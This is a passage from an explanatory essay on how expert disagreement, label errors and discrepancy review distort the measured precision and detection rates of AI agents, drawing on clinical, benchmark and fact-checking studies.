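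More seriously, with so few positives, kappa depends on a handful of labels. If expert B also marks one more of the cases that A marked, kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.57. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* provides a real example, in which reviewers rated 110 chatbot answers. On the two clinical scales, they gave the same rating 98.2% of the time, so they differed on two answers. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.491, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.019 to 1.000, consistent with anything from chance to perfect agreement.

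Kappa is undefined when both experts use the same single label for every case, because chance agreement is then 100% and the formula divides zero by zero. This happened in a check in *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), on a question where two reviews of 50 cases agreed every time. The paper recommends reading raw and chance-adjusted agreement together.

Evaluators still need to look at the counts if they use a different coefficient. For the two experts above, kappa is 0.49, but Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is about 0.99. Abou Mrad and colleagues ask evaluators to publish the full two-by-two table. In one of their constructed examples, clinicians consider 5 of 100 medical notes unsafe, and two automatic judges each agree with the clinicians on 95 notes. One judge misses all five unsafe notes, while the other catches all five but also flags five safe notes as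 unsafe.

Two experts can also report the same number of errors but flag different cases, so comparing totals can hide disagreement. In *HER2-Ultralow*, pathologists rescored 300 breast tumours for a protein that guides treatment. The pathologists each found a faint trace of the protein in a similar share of the tumours they placed in the lowest main category (43.1% to 44.6%), but their agreement on which tumours had the trace was low (kappa 0.17).

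### Slips, missing evidence and questions with several answers

Measures of agreement show how much experts disagree, but not why. An expert may have made a mistake, such as misreading a timestamp. The evidence may be incomplete, so experts fill the gaps with different assumptions. Or the question may have more than one defensible answer, as when a bad configuration and the missing check that let it through both contributed to a failure.

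Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to separate some of these causes. They treat a label as a measurement with error, much as survey researchers treat an answer to a questionnaire. The label $Y_{ijt}$ that annotator $i$ gives to case $j$ on occasion $t$ is the true label $\mu_j$ plus three sources of error:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

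Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the case, $\rho_i$ is a stable tendency of the annotator, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is the effect of temporary conditions such as tiredness or distraction. To estimate them separately, an evaluator needs several annotators to label the same cases, and needs those annotators to label at least some of the cases twice.

Chew and colleagues illustrate the idea with fact-checking. An annotator accepts the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then rejects it on a second reading. The second answer is a slip, since neither the claim nor the annotator's knowledge has changed. On a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, one annotator answers "true" both times and another answers "false" both times. This disagreement is stable, and in this example it comes from a difference in medical knowledge.

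A panel that labels operational incidents could also use repeat labelling, which is good at exposing slips. But disagreement that persists can come from either missing evidence or an open question. To tell which, the evaluator can ask the experts for their reasons or give them more evidence.

| What happens on a second reading | Likely cause | What to do with the label |
|---|---|---|
| One expert changes an answer on the same evidence | Slip | Correct it |
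| Experts keep disagreeing until they get further logs or measurements | Missing evidence | Mark the case as undecidable on the original evidence |
| Experts keep disagreeing with all the evidence and can each justify their answer | Several defensible answers | Accept each of those answers |

A stable difference can also mean that one expert lacks the relevant knowledge, as in the vitamin D example, so an answer isn't defensible just because an expert keeps giving it. Chew and colleagues extend their framework to tasks where the true label itself may differ between annotators, and provide a test for which version fits a task better. In a set of labels on whether one sentence follows from another, they found evidence of all the proposed sources of variation. How large each source would be for engineers reading logs is unknown.

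Disagreement between experts can have several causes at once. For *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists independently labelled the same 50 cases from a benchmark of cancer-treatment decisions. Oncologist A matched all 50 reference labels and Oncologist B matched 34, with a kappa of 0.553. Missing clinical information accounted for 7 of the 16 disagreements. In those cases, A applied the benchmark's definitions strictly, while B may have relied more on normal clinical practice. The missing information made the cases uncertain, and the oncologists then differed over how to handle that uncertainty. Reporting only their average agreement with the reference labels, 84%, would hide the difference between A's 100% and B's 68%.

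Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend deciding, for each criterion, how to interpret disagreement among experts. If experts disagree about whether a note contains an emergency instruction, they can check the note again and settle on one label, because the question is factual. Whether a note is complete enough is a matter of judgement, so the evaluator should keep the different answers and report where the software falls among them.

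Scoring against a single adjudicated label can penalise a good answer. Jiang and colleagues examined 20 diagnoses from one model, GPT-5.4, that matched none of the labelled code. Sixteen were wrong or incomplete, but the other four reconstructed how the failure happened and placed the fault at a different point where a programmer could have intervened.

### Estimating experts' error rates without known answers

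If every case had a known answer, an evaluator could count each expert's mistakes. Statisticians have developed methods for cases without known answers. The best known, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, is a latent-class model, called "latent" because nobody observes each case's true class.

The calculation starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote. It uses these answers to estimate how often each expert misses an error and how often each one marks an error-free case as having an error. It then calculates the probability that each case contains an error, giving more weight to experts with lower estimated error rates. It uses these probabilities to update the experts' error rates, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing much.

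The weighting relies on an assumption, which is that once the true state of a case is fixed, one expert's mistakes are unrelated to another's. This allows the calculation to multiply the evidence from each expert. With prevalence $\pi$, detection rates $D_1$ and $D_2$ and specificities $S_1$ and $S_2$, the odds that a case marked by both experts contains an error are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{D_1}{1-S_1} \times \frac{D_2}{1-S_2}$$

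Suppose 0.5% of cases contain an error, and two experts each detect 90% of errors and wrongly mark 1% of error-free cases. A mark from one expert raises the probability of an error from 0.5% to 31%. A mark from the second raises it to 98% if the experts make mistakes independently. But if they trained together, use the same dashboard and always make the same mistakes, the second mark adds no information and the probability stays at 31%.

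A different problem arises when all the experts miss the same errors. Suppose three experts label the 10,000 runs, and 10 of the 50 real errors leave no trace in the logs, so all three experts miss them. Each expert independently finds 90% of the other 40, and none marks an error-free run. On average, all three will mark about 29 runs, exactly two will mark about 10, and one expert alone will mark about one. These counts would be the same if there were only 40 errors, so the model will estimate 40 errors and a detection rate of 90%, when each expert actually finds an average of 36 of the 50 errors, or 72%.

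If all three experts miss an error, their labels can't reveal it, because a run without the error would get the same labels. Adding a fourth expert who reads the same logs wouldn't help. The evaluator would need outside information, such as further measurements or errors planted on purpose. Without it, an agent that used another source of data and found five of the missed errors would be marked as having raised five false alarms.

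An agent that shares the experts' blind spots will instead get a score that is too high. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, notes that such dependent errors can bias apparent performance in either direction, and calculates how large the effect could be in one dataset. Five pathologists had looked for cell nuclei in images of breast tissue, and a separate AI program had made a yes-or-no decision at 1,144 selected points. Olayinka estimated how often the program would agree with a new pathologist similar to those five.

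The estimate was 53% assuming no extra association between the program's decisions and the pathologist's. Assuming a moderate association in either direction gave a range of 50% to 56%, and assuming a very strong one gave a range of 42% to 63%. The strong associations are test values and may not occur in practice. Every calculation used the same pathologists' labels and the same program decisions, so the whole range comes from the assumption about association.

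### How the choice of panel changes the score

When experts disagree, an agent's score depends on whose labels the evaluator uses and how the evaluator combines them. In the earlier example, two experts each marked 10 of 1,000 cases, and five of those cases were the same. An agent that flags exactly the 10 cases expert A marked would find all of A's cases but only five of expert B's 10.

| A case counts as an error if | Errors in the reference labels | Agent's precision | Agent's detection rate |
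|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A marked it | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Expert B marked it | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Both marked it | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Either marked it | 15 | 100% | 67% |

The agent's output is the same in every row. The example is extreme because the agent agrees perfectly with one expert. But raw agreement between the experts is 99%, so readers might get no warning from a published agreement figure.

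Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which Misrai and others used an AI auditor to flag possible departures from medical guidelines in transcripts of 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists, working with the same guidelines and transcripts, then decided which flags were meaningful. Their agreement was only "slight to fair", which usually means a kappa below about 0.4. The auditor's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist's judgments served as the reference.

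Reviewers can interpret "meaningful" differently, so some of this disagreement may reflect different priorities more than mistakes. Engineers make a similar judgement when they decide whether an alert deserved their attention. In their later policy paper, Misrai and colleagues call for precise definitions, practice exercises and regular checks of agreement between reviewers. These should reduce disagreement caused by vague criteria, but they can't remove differences in what specialists value.

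Breast pathologists follow an established guideline when they score tumours for the protein HER2. In *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, Shamshoian and colleagues (2026) tested software that produces these scores. Twenty trained pathologists scored 200 cases with and without the software, and a separate panel of five experts provided the reference scores. The software's measured accuracy was "highly dependent on reference panel composition". An earlier preprint, *Impact of a machine learning-powered algorithm on pathologist HER2 IHC scoring*, reports that fewer than 70% of pathologists agreed in a significant fraction of cases. All of these people had trained in the same guideline, so hiring qualified experts is not enough to make panels interchangeable.

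An evaluator can show how much the choice of experts affects the result by reporting the agent's score against each expert separately, next to its score against the adjudicated labels. If the scores are close, the choice hardly matters for that agent. If they differ widely, a confidence interval around the adjudicated score will be too narrow, because it accounts for chance variation in the cases but not for the choice of experts.

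Comparisons may be more robust than absolute scores. Olayinka also compared the program's agreement with pathologists working unaided and with the same pathologists when they saw suggestions from other software. Both figures were about 54.7%, and the difference between them stayed near zero under most modelling assumptions, even when the figures moved by ten points or more. Individual readings were much less stable, with about one in five switching between agreeing and disagreeing with the program, in nearly equal numbers each way.

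This suggests that a panel could rank two agents correctly even if it can't tell how good either one is. But in Olayinka's simulations, the comparison failed when the program's errors were more closely linked to the pathologists' errors in one condition than in the other. The same could happen if one agent tended to make the same mistakes as the experts, which would raise its score even if it were no better than the other agent.

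## How repeated expert review changes labels and measured precision

An evaluator who can't have a panel review every case can still ask experts to read the cases where the agent and the reference label disagree. On a yes-or-no question, one of the two must be wrong, and if the label is wrong, correcting it changes the agent's score even though the agent hasn't changed.

### The review loop

Discrepancy review usually runs as a loop:

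1. The evaluator runs the agent on every case and compares its output with the current labels.
2. Software collects the disagreements, with the evidence for each side.
3. Experts weigh that evidence and keep the label, change it or mark the case as undecidable.
4. The evaluator issues the revised labels as a new version, with a list of the changes and the reasons for them.
5. The evaluator scores the agent's stored output again, this time against the new version.

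The last step uses stored output because a second run could give different answers, and the score could then change because of those answers as well as the revised labels. A new agent's output will differ from the labels in new places, so the review has to be repeated.

In the example of 10,000 runs, the first pass produces 82 disagreements. The agent flagged 76 cases that have no entry in the operating record and missed 6 errors that do. Experts read only these 82 cases. They don't read the 9,894 cases that were neither flagged by the agent nor entered in the record. Four of those contain errors, and missing them can inflate the measured detection rate.

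### How review changes the example's precision

Before the review, 24 of the agent's 100 flags match errors in the record, so measured precision is 24%. Of the 76 disputed flags, 16 are real errors and 60 are false alarms. If the experts judge all 76 correctly, they add the 16 errors to the labels and measured precision rises to its true value of 40%.

But suppose the experts also accept a fifth of the 60 false flags. That adds another 12 supposed errors, and measured precision becomes 52%. To see how the two kinds of decision combine, write $a$ for the share of the 16 real errors that the reviewers accept and $b$ for the share of the 60 false flags that they accept:

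$$\text{Measured precision} = \frac{24 + 16a + 60b}{100}$$

| Reviewers' decisions on the 76 disputed flags | Measured precision |
|---|---|
| No review | 24% |
| Accept all 16 real errors and no false flags | 40% |
| Accept all 16 real errors and 12 false flags | 52% |
| Accept 4 real errors and 12 false flags | 40% |

In the last row, the measured precision is correct even though the reviewers make 24 wrong decisions, because the 12 real errors they reject offset the 12 false flags they accept. Correct measured precision therefore doesn't show that the individual labels are correct.

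The formula also implies that lenient reviewers distort measured precision more than strict ones do. False flags outnumber real errors among the disputed cases by nearly four to one, so wrongly accepting 10% of the false flags adds 6 points, while wrongly rejecting 10% of the real errors subtracts only 1.6. This difference grows as errors become rarer. Measured precision would rise after a review with either careful or credulous reviewers, so the evaluator needs some measure of $b$.

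### Why reviewers accept too much or too little

Reviewers may accept false flags because the agent's answer sways them, which is also why panels label blind. To avoid this in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a study of the permissions an agent needs for a task, a reviewer labelled 60 randomly chosen records without seeing the model's decisions. Software then listed the disagreements. The study reports its results against both the original human labels and the reviewed ones, so readers can see how much the review changed. Its weakness is that the researcher who wrote the human labels also settled the disagreements.

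*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends also hiding the result the researcher expects. But in discrepancy review, the experts must eventually see the agent's evidence, because the agent may have found a log entry that everybody else overlooked.

A sensible compromise is for experts to record their own decision before reading the other side's reasons. Medical experts did this for *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of how to detect false statements in medical text. They found an error in 65% of sections on first reading and in another 20% after reading earlier annotators' comments, so almost a quarter of their final "error" verdicts came only after they read the comments. The error rates are high because the researchers had selected only sections already under suspicion. The comments may have pointed out real errors or merely persuaded the experts, but the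 researchers kept both decisions, so they know which verdicts to check again.

Reviewers also differ in how far they trust AI. In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment (2025), people corrected labels that an AI system had suggested for tables of emissions data. Those with a more negative attitude to AI changed more labels, including more that had been right. They were still more accurate overall, because they left fewer wrong labels in place. The measured precision of the same disputed flags could therefore depend on who reviews them.

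Even dedicated audits disagree about which tasks are faulty. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares four audits that looked for faults in 50 simulated airline-service tasks. The paper's manual check found 25 faulty tasks. An audit by Amazon AGI found 24, of which the manual check had also found 20. Two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported 35 and 33. Measured against the manual check, 17% to 34% of the findings in each of the other three audits were false alarms, though the manual check may also have contained mistakes.

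### The audit-then-score procedure in DeepFact

One way to measure reviewers' accuracy is to hide cases with known answers among the ones they review. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) did this over several rounds of review. It examines whether the scientific literature supports each claim in "deep research" reports, which are long documents that AI agents compile from web searches. Checking one claim can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of them. An engineer tracing an incident through logs faces a similar burden but works with different evidence, so the accuracy figures may not apply to operational work.

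Huang and colleagues call their version of the loop audit-then-score. Each claim has a verdict and a written rationale. An agent, the "challenger", checks the claim independently and must submit evidence if it reaches a different verdict. An auditor compares the two rationales and changes the verdict only if the challenger's rationale is stronger. The accepted changes go into a new version of the benchmark, and the challenger is scored only after that.

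The auditors were PhD students with first-author publications in their fields. They wrote research questions in their own specialities, had AI systems produce reports on them, and each chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 621 claims from 15 reports, which implies only five auditors at three reports each.

Among the 621 claims, Huang and colleagues hid 143 with known answers. For 120 of these, they took a real sentence from a report and added a mistake, such as a reversed cause and effect or a conclusion that went beyond the evidence. The other 23 were narrow, correct, cited claims that a language model and then a person had checked. The experts knew that some claims were tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but not which ones. About a month after the last round, the researchers revealed the test claims to the experts, who agreed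 with 99.3% of the intended answers.

In the first round, the experts labelled the claims alone. In the next three rounds, they audited successively stronger agents without knowing how good each one was.

| Round | Agent under audit | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on known-answer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
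| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | about 86% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

DeepFact-Eval is the team's own fact-checking agent. The experts got 87 of the 143 claims right at first (60.8%) and 130 at the end (90.9%).

Building the whole benchmark took more than 400 expert-hours, including work by in-house annotators. On the test set, the experts spent about two thirds of their time on the first set of labels and the remaining third on the three audits. The audits got shorter partly because fewer claims were in dispute. The experts also spent less time on each claim, and by the last two rounds a claim took under a third of the time it had taken at the start. Huang and colleagues attribute this speedup to the experts' growing familiarity with the reports. Accuracy kept rising, so the experts were probably not reading faster because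 they were tired.

A team short of expert time can review only some of the disagreements. Huang and colleagues replayed the audits as if experts had reviewed a random share of the disagreements in each round. Reviewing three quarters of them gave 89.5% accuracy after the third audit, close to the result of reviewing them all, while reviewing one quarter gave 76.2%. They also tested a stricter rule that changed a label only if an agent acting as a second auditor agreed with the human. This rule helped slightly in the second audit and hurt slightly in the third, by a single claim.

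### What the known-answer claims can measure

Huang and colleagues break down how individual answers changed, and the totals match the first audit. I calculated the claim counts in the table below by applying the published percentages to the 143 known-answer claims.

| Before the audit | Claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the agent right | 40 | 32 |
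| Only the expert right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

Working alone, the experts got 87 claims right and the agent got 104. After auditing the agent, the experts got 115 right because they adopted most of its correct answers and rejected most of its wrong ones. But in 4 of the 23 cases (about 17%) where the experts were right at first and the agent was wrong, the experts abandoned their correct answer.

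None of the 16 shared mistakes disappeared. As on a panel, a shared mistake usually creates no conflict to review. A later agent that gets the claim right can reopen it, which is a reason to repeat the loop with agents that differ from one another.

The 90.9% should be read with caution because 84% of the known-answer claims were constructed errors, so a reviewer who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The experts' first result of 60.8% shows that they were not rejecting everything and often accepted false claims. But only 23 claims can be used to measure how often a reviewer sees an error where there is none, which is $b$ in the precision formula. For an operational agent, an evaluator would have to hide both seeded errors and runs thoroughly verified as healthy among the disputed flags.

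The design also compares the same experts at different times, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing a claim again. A control group that reread its claims without an agent's help would have shown how much. I expect the agents' evidence accounts for most of the improvement, given how often the experts adopted a correct answer from the agent, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### When experts have to audit again

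Huang and colleagues plan to let agents do most future audits because expert time is scarce. The labels could gradually come to reflect the habits of the agents that propose and approve changes. To guard against this, experts will re-audit the benchmark once the accumulated changes exceed 5% of its verdicts. For the 621 test claims, the 32nd change would trigger a re-audit.

When errors are rare, the same rule would have no effect. Five per cent of 10,000 labels is 500 changes, and reviewing the 100 flags the agent raised in the example could not produce that many. Yet the review increased recorded errors from 30 to 46, a rise of more than half. Evaluators of operational agents would do better to measure changes as a share of the cases labelled as errors.

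Anyone who publishes a score should also name the version of the labels used, as Huang and colleagues require for their benchmark. Even when two agents are scored against the same version, the labels can favour the agent whose disagreements the experts have reviewed. Suppose a second agent also raises 100 flags and 40 are right, made up of 30 errors that the first agent found and all 10 that it missed. The revised labels contain only 46 of the 50 errors, because the other four were missing from both the record and the first agent's flags. The second agent flagged those four, but they are counted as false alarms, so its precision is measured at 36%, against 40% for the first, although the two are equally precise. The gap closes only after experts review the second agent's disagreements too.

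### Apparent agent errors that were label errors

Benchmarks in several fields have turned out to penalise correct answers. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a benchmark in which agents build data pipelines, which collect data from several sources, load it into a central store and turn it into tables for analysis. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, originally passed on 46 of the 203 required tables (22.7%). After the team corrected the benchmark, the same agent passed on 66 (32.5%).

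A second, stronger model investigated all 660 table columns that differed from the reference. For each one, it tried to write a query that would reproduce the reference values. A data engineer then read all the model's reports and attributed 442 of the mismatches to the agent and 218 to the benchmark.

| Fault in the benchmark | Columns | Example | What the team did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scoring program rejected an equivalent answer | 156 | The agent gave a growth rate as 0.0441, and the reference had 4.41 (per cent) | Revised the program |
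| The task description was ambiguous | 32 | "The 2010 season" in football, where a season spans two years | Left the task as it was |
| No reasonable query gave the reference values | 30 | The "most influential" users ranked about 306th by reputation | Removed the column |

Reviewers should check a proposed correction before accepting it, because the new label may also be doubtful. The model suggested new values for the 30 unreproducible columns. Three engineers then wrote their own queries without seeing these suggestions or the old reference. Pairs of engineers agreed on only 58% of the columns on average, and the engineers matched the model's values on 37%.

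Most of the improvement came from revising the scoring program, which on its own raised the number of correct tables from 46 to 61. Removing the bad columns alone raised it to 50. A scoring program could also reject a correct diagnosis because of its wording, for example if the label reads "memory exhaustion" and the agent answers "the process ran out of memory".

Zanoli and colleagues also report that 67 of the 81 failed tasks they audited (83%) contained at least one fault in the benchmark. Agent errors were present in 55 of those 67 tasks, so only 12 failed tasks had a benchmark fault and no agent error.

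The audit covered only mismatches, so it could hardly lower the score. Engineers separately checked 15 matching columns and confirmed that the agent's values were equivalent to the reference values. This check would not reveal mistakes shared by the agent and the reference.

Estimates of how often an agent was right also depend on how the evaluator treats undecided cases. Huang and colleagues ran their fact-checking agent on 188 claims from SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, and it disagreed with 29 labels. The evidence stored with 12 of those labels didn't support them. For the other 17, experts compared the explanation for the agent's answer with the one for the label, without knowing which was which. They sided with the agent on four and with the label on six, and couldn't settle seven.

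From this, Huang and colleagues estimate that the agent's accuracy was 94.7% rather than 84.6%. The estimate counts the agent as correct in all 12 cases where the label had poor evidence, though a poorly supported label can still be true. It also assumes that the agent would have proved correct in 40% of the unsettled cases. Crediting the agent with only the four cases that the experts decided in its favour gives an accuracy of about 87%.

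### Labels that are correct but too narrow

An accurate label can also cause a correct flag to be counted as a false alarm. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted a false statement in a set of source passages and had language models answer questions from them. Other runs of the same models then judged the answers against the original passages. The judges were told to report any factual error, but the label recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted statement. If a judge flagged an answer that had avoided the planted statement, the scoring counted a false alarm, even if the answer contained a different error.

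A reviewer read 25 of these apparent false alarms and found none that was genuine. In 22, the judge had found a different, real error. For example, one answer avoided the planted statement about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the commission with a change in lease accounting that the source attributed to another body. In two other cases, the label was wrong about the planted statement, and one case was unclear.

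Finding no real false alarms in 25 cases is compatible with a true share of up to about 12%. That figure comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of cases to get an approximate 95% upper limit and assumes a random sample. Selvam and Ghosh instead picked cases to cover different kinds of answer, and only one person judged them, so they offer the review as an explanation of the apparent false alarms, not as an estimate of their frequency. They also found that two of 23 apparent detections and three of nine apparent misses were mislabelled, so the label errors did not all count against the judges.

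Testing an operational agent with seeded errors can understate its precision. If an engineer plants 20 faults in a working system, the system may also have faults the engineer doesn't know about. When the agent flags one of these, labels that cover only the planted faults will count it as a false positive until someone investigates.

### Auditing labels before the test

Evaluators can check their labels before scoring an agent, as Poon, Goneos and colleagues (2026) did in *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding*. In their benchmark, agents reconstruct the molecules and laboratory steps in protocols for genetic sequencing. The reference answers come from a public collection compiled by hand.

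The AI agent Claude Code compared each record with the original documents and proposed corrections. A human expert accepted, revised or rejected every substantive proposal. Of the 69 findings that remained after this review, 54 (78%) were mistakes in the old hand-made records. One record had labelled a six-letter stretch of DNA as a tag for counting molecules, but the source showed that it identified one of 96 wells on a laboratory plate.

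Other findings came from the source documents. One document printed a 57-letter sequence in one place but implied 58 letters in another. The team kept the longer version, which fitted the final molecule, and recorded the conflict.

An agent that read the documents correctly would have lost marks because of these 54 mistakes, but no agent had yet taken the test, so they weren't apparent agent errors. The 78% is a share of the confirmed findings, not the share of records that were wrong.

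Claude Code helped audit the labels and also took the finished test, which is a possible weakness. The expert approved every change but was less likely to see a mistake that Claude Code had missed in the audit. Claude Code might then repeat that mistake in the test and get credit for it. The results show no obvious advantage for Claude Code, as each of the four systems tested came first on one of the four main measures. A second audit with a different agent would be a stronger check.

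### Telling better labels from a better agent

A score can rise because the labels improved or because the agent did. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the agent improved, in a support service for researchers who use the supercomputers at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility. A chatbot answers users' questions, and a separate diagnostic system reads the logs to identify why an answer failed, for example because the documentation lacked the information or because the search didn't find it. The agreement scores are for the diagnostic system, not the chatbot.

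In a pilot, one of the researchers reviewed 97 of the chatbot's answers, and the diagnostic system agreed with the researcher on the cause in 53. The team then repaired the system's input signals, and agreement rose to 77. The number of answers the system wrongly blamed on missing documentation fell from ten to four. Agreement rose here because the system had improved, whereas the agent in the running example gained 16 points of precision without being changed.

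The pilot couldn't show how well the repaired system would do on new cases, because the team had used the same 97 answers to design its categories and rules. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues therefore built a separate reference of 150 answers from other conversations. Three scientists labelled them and a fourth settled disagreements, although about two thirds of the answers got only one expert's label. The team then froze the labels, used 98 answers to guide improvements and reserved 52 for testing. After three accepted changes, agreement rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 answers. On the reserved answers it rose from 35 to 40 of 52, which is encouraging but a gain of only five answers.

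The team also measured how much the output varies by chance. They reworded an instruction without changing its meaning and ran the system twice on 171 answers. The diagnosis changed for 9 answers in one run and 11 in the other, and only two answers changed both times. Two of the three changes the team accepted raised agreement by only three answers each, which chance alone might produce. To guard against this, the team named in advance the cases each change should fix and the cases it should leave alone. They rejected nine other proposed changes on this basis.

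When both the labels and the agent have changed, an evaluator can separate the effects by scoring each version of the agent against each version of the labels. Suppose developers change the agent in the running example so that it no longer raises 20 of its false flags but still raises all 40 correct ones.

| | Original record | Labels after expert review |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, 100 flags | 24% | 40% |
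| Improved agent, 80 flags | 30% | 50% |

Measured precision rose from 24% to 50%. The label review accounted for 16 points of that rise, and improvements to the agent, measured on the reviewed labels, accounted for the other 10. Reporting only the overall rise would give the developers too much credit.

Zanoli and colleagues give three of the four corresponding numbers for their data-pipeline benchmark. Under the original scoring, an older model passed on 2 of the 203 tables and a newer one passed on 46. Under the corrected scoring, the newer model passed on 66. They don't give the older model's result under the corrected scoring, but if its output still exists, computing that result would take little more than running the new scoring program.

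## How reviewing only the agent's flags inflates measured detection

Expert review of the disputed flags raised measured precision in the running example from 24% to its true value of 40%, but it made the measured detection rate less accurate. The operating record alone gives a detection rate of 80%, which happens to be correct. After the review, the measured rate is 87%, even though the reviewers made no mistakes. It rises because reviewing only the agent's flags can add errors the agent found to the labels, but not errors it missed.

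### Deriving the bias

Let $A$ be the number of real errors that the agent flagged and $M$ the number that it missed. The true detection rate is $A/(A+M)$, here 40 of 50. A perfect review of the flags puts all $A$ errors into the labels. An error that the agent missed gets into the labels only if staff had already entered it in the operating record. Write $r$ for the share of missed errors that staff recorded. Then

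$$\text{Measured detection} = \frac{A}{A + rM}$$

Staff recorded 6 of the 10 errors the agent missed, so $r$ is 0.6 and measured detection is 40/46, or 87%. The other four errors are not counted because neither the agent nor the staff noticed them. In discrepancy review, experts also check the six errors that staff recorded and the agent missed, but confirming those leaves the total at 46.

The figure was correct before the review only because the record omitted the same share of flagged errors as of missed ones. The review added the omitted flagged errors but not the omitted missed ones. Such a review can still bring the figure closer to the truth if the record omitted a much larger share of flagged errors than of missed ones. Had staff recorded only 12 of those 40 flagged errors, measured detection would have gone from 67% to 87%, against a true 80%. But even after a perfect review of the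 flags, the figure is too high unless the record contains every missed error.

| Share of missed errors in the record ($r$) | Measured detection, agent that finds 40 of 50 | Measured detection, agent that finds 20 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 40% |
| 60% | 87% | 53% |
| 30% | 93% | 69% |
| 10% | 98% | 87% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

An incomplete record of missed errors inflates the weaker agent's measured detection rate more than the stronger agent's. When staff record only a tenth of the missed errors, the measured gap between the two shrinks from 40 points to 11. When they record none, an agent that found only one error would still score 100%.

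The value of $r$ may also fall after an agent goes into service. If engineers come to rely on its alerts and do less checking of their own, they will record fewer of the errors it misses. Measured detection would then rise even though the agent had not improved.

Lenient reviewers increase the bias. If they also accept 12 of the 60 false flags as real errors, the labels contain 58 supposed errors, of which the agent flagged 52, and measured detection reaches 90%.

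### Discrepant resolution in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem since the 1990s under the names discrepant resolution and discrepant analysis. A laboratory compares a new test with an older, imperfect one and runs a third test, the resolver, only on the samples where the two disagree. Here, the agent is like the new test, the operating record is like the older one, and the expert reviewers are like the resolver.

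Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, write the resolved label as a formula. Let $x$ be the new test's answer, $z$ the older test's and $e$ the resolver's, each equal to 1 for positive and 0 for negative:

$$\text{Label} = xz + x(1-z)e + (1-x)ze$$

When the two tests agree, the formula uses their shared result as the label, even if both are wrong. The resolver affects the label only when they disagree. This is the same as a majority vote among the two tests and the resolver, so the new test's own result counts as one of the votes on the label used to score it.

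The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises makers of medical tests not to score a test this way. It gives an example with 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition.

| New test | Older test | People | Of whom have the condition | Who decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | Nobody checks; positive |
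| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | Resolver |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | Resolver |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | Nobody checks; negative |

The new test detects 44 of the 51 people with the condition, or 86%. Suppose the resolver is right about all nine disagreements. The new test then appears to detect 45 of the 46 people labeled positive, or 98%. This rate is too high because the resolver never examined the six people whom both tests missed, or the one healthy person for whom both were positive.

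The FDA calls discrepant resolution "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect reference. One of its objections is that the method can turn disagreements into agreements but never the reverse, so apparent agreement would improve even if a coin flip settled each disagreement. If the evaluator in the running example tossed a coin for each of the 82 disagreements, this would, on average, add 38 of the disputed flags to the labels and remove three of the six recorded misses. Measured precision would rise to 62% and measured detection to 95%.

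The new test was right in eight of the nine resolved cases and the older test in one, so the new test is right more often. The FDA accepts this conclusion if the resolver is a proper reference standard, but warns that the comparison can't show how much better the new test is.

### When the test and the reference share mistakes

The bias is larger when the agent and the staff tend to miss the same errors. Subtil and colleagues explain that two medical tests may miss the same cases because both detect severe cases easily and miss mild ones, or because both work on the same biological principle. In their calculations, the new test's measured sensitivity generally rises as its mistakes overlap more with those of the older test.

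Overlap of this kind lowers $r$ in the formula for measured detection. A slight drift in a measurement that both the agent and the staff miss, for example, never becomes a disagreement. But staff who learn of problems from customers' complaints may record exactly the errors that leave no trace in the logs the agent reads, in which case $r$ is high and the bias is small.

Shared false alarms inflate precision in the same way. A scheduled oil change may produce both a work order and an unusual sensor reading. If the agent flags the reading and the evaluator treats the work order as a recorded error, the flag counts as correct and nobody reviews it.

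The resolver can also make the same mistakes as the test. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* (2017) examined studies of a test that finds gut infections by copying the germs' genetic material. When this test and the standard methods disagreed, four studies settled the matter with other tests that use the same technique, so the resolver was not independent. It usually confirmed infections that only the new test had found, but it also tended to confirm those that only the standard methods had found, so it didn't simply favour the new test. An evaluator who uses a language model to settle disputes about an agent built on a similar model should expect some dependence, though not always in the agent's favour.

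### The case for discrepancy review

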